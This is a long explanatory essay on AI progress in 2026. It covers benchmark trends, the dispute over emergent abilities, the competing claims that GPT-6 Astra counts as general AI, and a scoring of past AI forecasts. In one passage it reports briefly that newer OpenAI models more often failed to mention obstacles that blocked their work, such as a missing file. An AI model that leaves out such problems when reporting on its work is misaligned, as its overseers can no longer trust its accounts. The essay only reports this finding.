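The designers of ARC-AGI-3 suspect that companies trained models on puzzles like those in the test's first two versions, because a developer can generate millions of them and check the answers automatically. They noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the colour code from those versions in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. If they are right, part of the rise in scores came from training general models on a narrow task. They built the third version to resist this, with private games unlike the public ones. GPT-6 Astra's result on it is therefore better evidence of learning, though a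 company could generate many practice games as well.

### Smooth averages and sudden tasks

Progress looks gradual on measures that combine many tests. The research group Epoch AI merges scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. The best available model's score rose in a nearly straight line at about 6 points a year until reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and in another at about 14 points a year afterwards. Since the end of 2024, no record-setting model has beaten the previous record by much more than three points, which is less than three months of progress at the newer rate.

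A benchmark's average score can rise smoothly even when performance on each task jumps suddenly. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and each month models go from always failing one more task to always solving it. The average then rises by one percentage point a month.

Researchers have long disputed whether single abilities really appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that researchers could not predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Adding three-digit numbers was a standard example. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model got 80%.

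Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump comes mostly from the scoring. The test counts an answer as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and the digits are independent, it gets an answer of k digits right with probability pᵏ. For three digits this gives:

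| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% |
| 43% | 8% |
| 75% | 42% |
| 93% | 80% |

Steady improvement in accuracy on each digit, from 20% to 43% to 93%, would produce the jump that Wei's team pointed to. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave credit for partly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic scores improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

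Wei answered that people want the exact answer in arithmetic, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that some abilities stay no better than guessing until the training loss falls below a certain value and then improve, even under smooth scoring. So the scoring explains much of the suddenness, but probably not all of it.

For a forecaster, the two sides are compatible. Forecasters can extrapolate a smooth measure where one exists, but the events they ask about are usually all-or-nothing, and the same formula applies to them. An agent that performs each step of a 100-step job correctly 99% of the time, and cannot repair its mistakes, finishes the job 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. The improvement per step is under one percentage point, but to a user the system would seem to go from not working to working.

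### Late 2026: research mathematics and office work

Mathematics is the clearest strength. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks. In September it proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society reports that, according to OpenAI, an unreleased model produced the proof and GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it. GPT-6 Astra also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of problems that can take specialists weeks to solve.

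The same model did much worse at some ordinary work. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of a computer's normal programs, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests tasks done by typing commands, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests the automation of business processes. These percentages are not directly comparable, because each test's makers chose how hard to make it. Still, many office workers could do a fair share of the computer tasks, while very few could do any of the mathematics.

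Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) gave other examples in the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February. Leading systems had trouble counting the objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space and recovering from simple errors during long tasks. Such lists soon go out of date. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's previous model scored 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0 and took about 75 minutes per task, while the new one took about 40 minutes.

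*ARC-AGI-3* explains the pattern by arguing that reasoning models do best where the underlying model already knows enough about the field and a program can check exactly whether an answer is right. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions, so a company can run millions of practice problems without a human marker. The paper also argues that "jagged" is the wrong word, because models remain tied to what they have trained on. The explanation fits the evidence well, but the claim that models remain tied to their training looks weaker since September, when GPT-6 Astra learned games it had not seen, though those games also show exactly when a level is won.

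In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, expected the same division. He called the system impressive but predicted that it would do best where answers can be checked and have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, reported mixed results on work that is hard to check. The new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

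## Why do experts disagree about whether general AI has already arrived?

Experts disagree about whether general AI has arrived because they use different definitions and accept different kinds of evidence. Language models have met the loosest definitions for years, but no system meets the strictest. People who share a definition can still disagree about whether to judge a model by its best or worst results, and whether the notes and software it works with count as part of it. These disagreements drew wide attention in September 2026, when two of the industry's best-known executives said that AGI was here.

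### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether this model met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026).

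OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once tied the companies' rights to the arrival of AGI. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, report that a leaked agreement defined AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. The companies have since replaced the AGI trigger with a fixed term. Siegler argues that AGI has become a marketing term, so OpenAI loses nothing by using it. That fairly describes the incentive, but a company can have a commercial reason to say something true. Brockman gave a fuller account in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but no such moment came. He guessed that most people would place the threshold at the previous model, GPT-6 Astra or the next one.

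Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so, since OpenAI had trained the model on Nvidia's chips (Fortune, 2026). Huang had also made the claim in March, under an unusual test. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon AI could start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion. Huang said it already could, but added that Fridman hadn't required the company to keep that value, according to another Fortune report (2026).

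Later in September, at the All-In Summit, Huang again agreed that AGI was here. According to 龙's Chinese report on the event, *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠”*, he said a self-driving car doesn't have to make him an omelette to be superintelligent at driving. A car that can only drive is ordinary narrow AI. Within six months, Huang had used "AGI" both for a system that could found a large company and for one that does a single job.

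### What the AGI Society compared

The AGI Society, which runs the main research conference on general AI, responded to both men on 10 September. It pointed out that neither had given a definition, test or threshold for AGI, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. So it collected the tests researchers had proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 and compared GPT-6 Astra's published results with them.

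GPT-6 Astra had strong results on several of the abilities these tests cover, such as learning unfamiliar games and solving hard mathematics. It did less well on two broad sets of difficult tasks, scoring 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. The Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and for the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain from its design. Other proposed tests need a robot, such as Steve Wozniak's, in which a machine must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The Society notes that nobody has directly evaluated the model on some of the abilities researchers have proposed.

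The Society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. For example, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from an unreleased model, so it is weak evidence on whether GPT-6 Astra is general. Metaculus had written its "unified" rule to prevent the same mistake.

### The case that general AI is here

Three years earlier, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had published *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They argued that the best language models were general because they could discuss almost any subject and do tasks that nobody had trained them to do. The models had many flaws, they wrote, but so did ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

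Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language made AI general, because people can ask a model that has mastered language to do an open-ended range of things. He calls language "AGI-complete", reversing the older idea of an AI-complete problem, because he thinks a machine acquires general intelligence by mastering language. He does not say the same of people, since patients who lose language after brain damage can often still do mathematics or play chess.

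His use of "general" is consistent and separates breadth from skill. But under this definition GPT-3 was arguably AGI in 2020, when it got most things wrong, and few people who had been forecasting general AI would have said it was what they meant.

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by Chen, Belkin and colleagues published in *Nature* in February 2026, used a stricter standard and still answered yes. It proposed three levels of evidence, summarised by Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues judged that leading models had already reached the expert level,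 and they did not require the superhuman level, which few people reach.

Some experts who think general AI has already arrived argue mainly that critics hold machines to standards no person meets. Nobody excels at everything, they say, so a few weak areas cannot disqualify a machine. They also deny that general intelligence needs a body, and point to Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They object to sceptics who demand a harder task each time a machine succeeds at the last one.

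The comparison with people is fair about knowledge but weaker about learning. A physicist who knows no law could study it for three years and practise. A model often has other kinds of gaps, such as miscounting the objects in a picture, which it cannot always close by trying. Toby Walsh, who sits on AI100's standing committee, judges systems by such gaps. He told Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he was confident GPT-6 Astra would fail at something trivial that an eight-year-old can do. Chen and colleagues could accept that without changing their argument, because they judge a system by what it can do.

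### The case that it is not

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied that the four researchers who wrote the *Nature* comment had changed the meaning of AGI. They argued that the people who introduced the term meant flexible competence in new situations, and that a high score on a fixed test is poor evidence of that, especially when developers train on similar questions. They also argued that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs of people, and the birds could do this with new photographs, but nobody concluded that they could reason about people.

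They add the example of people and language models rating the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but where the evidence was mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

This argument, unlike Searle's, concerns what a system will do rather than whether it understands. Two systems that agree on every test so far may behave differently when conditions change, and knowing how each works is one way to anticipate that. The question is whether language models do fail in new conditions, and some of the evidence has changed since the three wrote. They dismissed AI's mathematical proofs as mostly a recombination of known techniques, sometimes on obscure problems, but the Navier–Stokes problem is well known. GPT-6 Astra also learned games that it had not seen, which is much closer to the flexibility they asked for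 than a written exam is. Their argument is stronger on reliability, since models still need a good deal of human checking on long jobs.

Marcus has also said in advance what would impress him. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, about whether AI could do ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks are:

- follow an unseen film, including its plot twists, and summarise it accurately
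- read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- write engaging short biographies without inventing anything
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
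- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

Marcus and Brundage agreed that success at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of them. That looks too severe for at least two of the tasks. The model mastered nearly all the games in ARC-AGI-3, although those are much simpler than commercial games, and it put the Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer could check.

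Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a consultancy blog post, objects that several of the tasks in Marcus's bet describe superintelligence, and accuses him of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult, but the bet is about ten months older than that definition, so the accusation is unfair. The objection about difficulty is sound. Three of the ten tasks call for prize-winning work, so a system that does eight must do at least one of those. Very few people, if any, could do eight, so the list tests whether one machine can match many specialists.

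### Is AGI the right thing to argue about?

Some critics think the argument over whether AGI has arrived is a distraction. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no level of AI ability will have sudden effects. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Observers of the first test knew immediately that it had worked, and the military effects followed within weeks. In their view, AI affects the economy only as companies redesign their work around it, which takes years or decades, so declaring that AGI has arrived would give businesses and governments nothing definite to act on.

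The effects visible in 2026 mostly fit this view. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already so strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?"), a 2026 commentary from the Chinese site 虎嗅网, cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to add staff. It also cites a finding that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% below what researchers expected. These changes are gradual and mixed, and neither began with a product launch.

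Particular abilities can have immediate consequences. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because the model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems, and that it planned to limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's position on the term "general AI", because OpenAI responded to a specific ability rather than to the model's generality. It counts somewhat against their view that AI's effects will be slow. AI that speeds up its own development would be the largest challenge to that view. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was the first of its models to be trained with other models playing a significant part in the supervision.

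Hanna and Bender reject the term "AGI" altogether. They hold that it has no precise meaning and that its users choose definitions to suit their finances. Mark Zuckerberg has said he has no short definition, and Microsoft and OpenAI defined it by a sum of money. Hanna and Bender argue that this vagueness helps companies win investment and public funds, and lets politicians present a future machine as the answer to homelessness or climate change.

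Some of this criticism now has support from inside the industry. Information Age reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". But a vague term can still have clear cases, as "tall" does, and a pocket calculator is clearly not AGI. Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as programs that are proficient at one thing, predicting words, which is accurate about how the programs are trained but was already wrong in 2025 about what they can do.

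### One model under six definitions

Most of the dispute over GPT-6 Astra disappears when people say how they define general AI. Some forecasters use the last definition in the table for the most advanced systems.

| Definition | GPT-6 Astra | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Does many tasks nobody trained it for (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Meets | GPT-3 already did so in 2020 |
| Works at expert level in several fields (Chen and colleagues) | Meets | Mathematics, science and programming |
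| Matches a well-educated adult across ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Undecided | Whether written notes count as long-term memory |
| Is highly autonomous and outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Undecided on a computer; fails if physical work counts | Reliability on long jobs, and what "work" includes |
| Can do most human professions as well as a typical person (Müller and Bostrom) | Fails | Most jobs need a body or a physical presence |
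| Matches the best experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | Fails | Expert at mathematics, far weaker at automating business processes |

Physical jobs affect whether AI meets the two definitions based on work. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46% of all wages. A model with no body that could do all of those jobs perfectly would still cover well under half of all jobs, so it would fail Müller and Bostrom's test. Measured by wages, it would fall just short of "most economically valuable work", although doing the computer tasks in other jobs could take it past half. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, doubts that wages should be the measure, since what counts as valuable work depends on labour markets and on what a society chooses to reward.

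GPT-6 Astra has not mastered all computer work either. According to 虎嗅网, it could work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at an 80% success rate. The same commentary describes a small San Francisco shop run entirely by an AI system, which fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in the shop's first four months. Bauschard (2026) weighs similar evidence in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, a newsletter for teachers, and settles on the label "Proto-AGI".

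The definition based on a well-educated adult also leaves unclear what counts as part of the system. Agents now keep notes as they work, which lets them carry information from one stage to the next. When Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman whether real AGI would have to keep learning in some deeper way, he called it a detail whether a system stores its memories in its parameters or in a notepad, as long as it adapts to the person using it. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such methods as workarounds that hide a missing ability. People use notebooks too, which supports Brockman's view, but they also remember what they learned last year without one, whereas GPT-6 Astra, according to 虎嗅网, discards the notation it invents for one task and cannot build on it in the next.

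Experts would still disagree about the future even if they agreed on a definition of general AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* observes that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

### Does a vague destination matter from far away?

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, disagrees with people who think the term is too vague to be useful. He argues that a vague destination is clear from far away, and that people dispute it only as they get close. A driver leaving Edinburgh for London doesn't need to know whether Watford counts as part of London. That question comes up an hour from the end of the journey, when it may seem to be the only one that matters.

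虎嗅网 draws the opposite conclusion from the same dispute: if AI had crossed the threshold, the argument would have stopped. This assumes there is only one threshold. If AI meets the different definitions of AGI over twenty years, people will argue throughout that time, and the argument shows only that some definition remains unmet. It could last even longer because, as Agüera y Arcas told Musser, many people now use "AGI" to ask whether a machine is conscious or has a soul.

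A simple calculation shows how far Irving's reply helps forecasters. Suppose AI meets the loosest reasonable definition in 2020 and the strictest in 2040.

| Year of the forecast | Years until the loosest definition | Years until the strictest definition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 50 | 70 | 1.4 |
| 2000 | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| 2015 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

The definitions are twenty years apart in every row, but that gap matters much less to someone forecasting from 1970 than to someone forecasting more recently. Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction was wrong under every definition in use. A 2015 forecast of general AI by 2030 could be right or wrong depending on the definition. The two Metaculus questions resemble the last row, since in October 2025 one median forecast was about two years away and the other nearly eight.

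Vague definitions of general AI probably did less harm to distant forecasts than to near ones, provided that the dates when AI would meet each definition are close together compared with how far away they are. Nobody could have known in advance that the dates would be close, and the surveys suggest that many experts did not believe it. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the gap between the forecast dates for "every task" and "every occupation" was longer than the wait for the earlier date. Both questions had careful definitions, so sharper wording alone does not make distant answers agree.

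The comparison with a road trip also leaves out the difficulty of measuring the remaining distance. A driver can read it from road signs, but a researcher in 1990 had no comparable measure of how far machines were from general intelligence, and would have lacked one even with an exact definition of the term.

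## How wrong were the forecasts, and was the distinction to blame?

Since 2016, experts have mostly expected AI to reach milestones on tests and in research later than it did, sometimes by decades. Some company leaders have expected it to change jobs sooner than it did. The distinction between narrow and general AI probably explains part of the largest errors, which were in mathematics, but not most of the error overall, because forecasters also expected progress to be too slow on single benchmarks, where the question never mentioned general AI.

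### The milestones of 2016

AI Impacts' 2016 survey offers the longest record. It covered high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 32 specific milestones. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) call the milestones "narrow" and explain that they wrote the HLMI definition to capture the idea of general AI. Respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, by mid-2026. The table shows eight of the milestones and one occupation from the same survey.

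| Task | Year given a 50% chance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2019 | Not met by February 2023 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Met on time |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop assistant | 2022 | Not met by February 2023 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Met at about that time |
| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | Met in 2023 |
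| Do a truck driver's job | 2027 | Open |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | Open |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Met in 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2059 | Largely met in 2026 |

Several of these verdicts involve judgement. The essay verdict rests on GPT-4's top grade, in March 2023, on the Advanced Placement US History exam, which includes essays. The Putnam verdict rests on DeepSeek's report in November 2025 that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper. The theorem milestone also required AI to choose the theorems, which is harder to confirm, but the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that language models could now solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics (Tao, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026).

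The forecast for truck driving may turn out close or somewhat early. The company Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in 2025, but that covers a small part of the job. It is too soon to judge the forecast for writing a bestseller, though *Forecasting AI Progress* shows that researchers surveyed in 2019 expected many milestones sooner than those surveyed in 2016.

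Levermore (2023) graded all 32 milestones in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. He estimated that the forecasts implied about 9 successes by then, and he counted 10. He also calculated the experts' Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and its outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. When Levermore multiplied all their waiting times by 1.5, the score worsened to 0.27, and when he divided them by 1.5, it worsened to 0.29.

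In early 2023, the forecasts for narrow tasks looked accurate on average. Most of the visible error came later, when AI reached milestones that respondents had not expected until the 2050s.

### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI's scores on four benchmarks. Two of them, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH is a set of competition math problems, and MMLU is a set of questions on 57 subjects that Metaculus also uses in its strong AGI question. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt 2022) compares the forecasts with the results for June 2022.

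| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The best MATH score had been 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was too fast. The miss was partly luck, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the forecast fell due. Hypermind, the platform that ran the contest, also limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities. But Steinhardt had separately paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for forecasts without that limit, and the one for 2026 put 50.3% at around the 75th percentile.

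Researchers in the field probably did no better. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, someone told them the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the following year, which he recounts in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). This time he was close on both benchmarks, with the MATH result at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the contest's participants underestimated progress again in 2023.

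In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts from 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
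| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These are low probabilities for four things that all happened, and the people with the best general record gave the lowest. But the same kind of model produced all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

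### The proofs of 2026

The forecasts were most wrong about mathematical research. In December 2024, respondents to AI Impacts' survey predicted that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came 21 months later. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of code long, and that two organisations behind the proof checker Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists both results among the year's prominent examples.

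Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof, so the proof might not count under a rule that required AI to work alone. The forecast was wrong either way, because the Navier–Stokes result came first.

Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of 339 specialists who answer regular surveys, did better but still expected progress to be far slower than it was. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. Todd, who sat on the panel, had given a 7% chance by December 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted the breakthroughs. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

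### Todd's scoring of the expert panel

In October 2026 Todd compared the panel's other forecasts with what had happened. The median expert had expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and only 23% of experts had expected a score of 90% or more by then. AI reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd had forecast a score of 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average expert's forecast, but the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025.

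The time horizon is the length of task that AI completes at a stated success rate. Most panel members expected it to reach about three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026. When the spring survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). According to Todd, a model passed three hours that same month, and the research group METR published its result before the survey closed. The new record belongs to one model, and the 70 minutes attributed to GPT-6 Astra is well below it.

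The panel also underestimated AI revenue and use. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue (the current rate scaled up to a year) of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. They correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on total employment or economic output by now.

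Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, that AI experts did better, and that company leaders were a little too optimistic. He estimates that what the leaders said would take six months took six to eighteen. His assessment is fairly credible because he says he also underestimated the pace of progress.

### A year of forecasts that were nearly right

Not every group underestimated the pace of AI progress. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people, most of them early in their AI careers, to predict results for the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* grades their predictions.

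| Measure | Level when the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer's programs) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
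| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The participants underestimated revenue by nearly half but overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

These participants expected general AI unusually soon, and half put HLMI at 2030 or earlier. Epoch AI found that those who expected HLMI after 2030 made slightly more accurate forecasts in the survey than the rest, though the difference was not statistically significant. Someone can expect high benchmark scores and still think general AI is far off if they doubt that benchmarks measure it.

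### Forecasts that came too early

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI taking over software development and then AI research within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who had helped write the scenario, scored it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They calculated a pace for each numerical prediction, where 1 means events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means they took twice as long. The overall pace was about 0.65 in February 2026, and a preliminary update in July raised it to about 0.75.

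At a pace of 0.65, an event the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen about thirteen months late. At 0.75, it would happen eight months late. Both estimates assume a constant pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo doubt because they expect growth in computing power and staff to slow.

The scenario, which many readers dismissed as hype, was too high on some measures and too low on others. It put the best SWE-bench Verified score at 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. It put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $18 billion, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. By September 2026, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, while the scenario had its largest company at $38 billion.

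Forecasts about entire jobs and general intelligence did worse. AI Forecast Ledger, a site that grades well-known public predictions, had settled five by September 2026, four of them as misses. One miss was Geoffrey Hinton's advice about radiologists. In the other three, Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman predicted that agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code. The one hit was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Five cases are very few, and the site picks the most prominent claims, which are more likely to be extreme.

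Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. It finds that experts then stopped discussing human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because the first wave had failed. A second wave of hype, in the early 1980s, concerned expert systems, which were narrow programs for commercial use. Forecasters have therefore been too optimistic about both narrow and general AI.

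### Did language and mathematics surprise people more than games?

If the distinction caused the errors, forecasters should have predicted dates that were too late for tasks that seemed to need general intelligence, and less late, or even too early, for tasks that seemed narrow. The 2016 survey allows a rough test. Its designers called all 32 milestones narrow, including writing a bestseller and proving theorems, so the test has to use the older division between games, which counted as narrow, and language, which seemed to need a whole mind.

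Levermore lists the years by which the median respondent gave each milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Drawing a straight line between those points gives a probability for any year. For example, the median respondent gave translation a 10% chance by year 3 and a 50% chance by year 7, which makes about 35% after five and a half years, when Levermore scored the forecasts. Adding up these probabilities across the milestones gives the number of successes the forecasts implied.

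| Kind of milestone | Number | Successes implied by the forecasts | Successes by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games and robots | 10 | 4.1 | 1 |
| Language and code | 11 | 2.7 | 5 |
| Images, sound, mathematics and the rest | 11 | 2.4 | 4 |
| All | 32 | 9.2 | 10 |

The total is almost right because respondents expected progress too early on games and robots and too late on language and code, and these errors cancel out. If the milestones were independent, the chance of at most one success in the games and robots group would be under 2%. The true chance is higher because progress on similar tasks tends to happen together.

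The distinction would produce this pattern, but it has another explanation. After 2019 the leading laboratories moved their money and staff from games to language models, and few people were still trying to build systems that could master Angry Birds. The question was only whether a well-funded laboratory *could* do each task within a year, but Levermore could count only what laboratories had made public. Robotics also advanced slowly, for reasons that have little to do with breadth.

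The experts were also only modestly wrong about the order of the milestones. When Levermore randomly reassigned the forecast dates among the milestones, the Brier score worsened from 0.21 to 0.31, so the experts knew a good deal about which tasks would come first. They gave AI an even chance of answering open-ended questions within ten years, and it did so in under seven. That forecast was too slow, but people who thought the task required general intelligence would have expected it to take much longer.

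### Comparing the misses in mathematics

Mathematics allows a sharper test because forecasters have predicted dates for both single benchmarks and achievements that seemed to need original insight. Dividing the expected wait by the actual wait makes forecasts over different time spans comparable.

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score above 50% (Steinhardt's contest, 2021) | 3.9 years | 0.9 years | about 4 |
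| FrontierMath score of 75% (expert panel, 2025) | 5.5 years | 1.25 years at most | at least 4 |
| Putnam contest (2016 survey) | 34 years | 9.4 years | about 4 |
| Publishable theorems (2016 survey) | 43 years | about 10 years | about 4 |
| Millennium Prize problem (expert panel, 2025) | about 11 years | 1.25 years | about 9 |
| Millennium-type problem (AI Impacts, 2024) | about 29 years | 1.75 years | about 17 |

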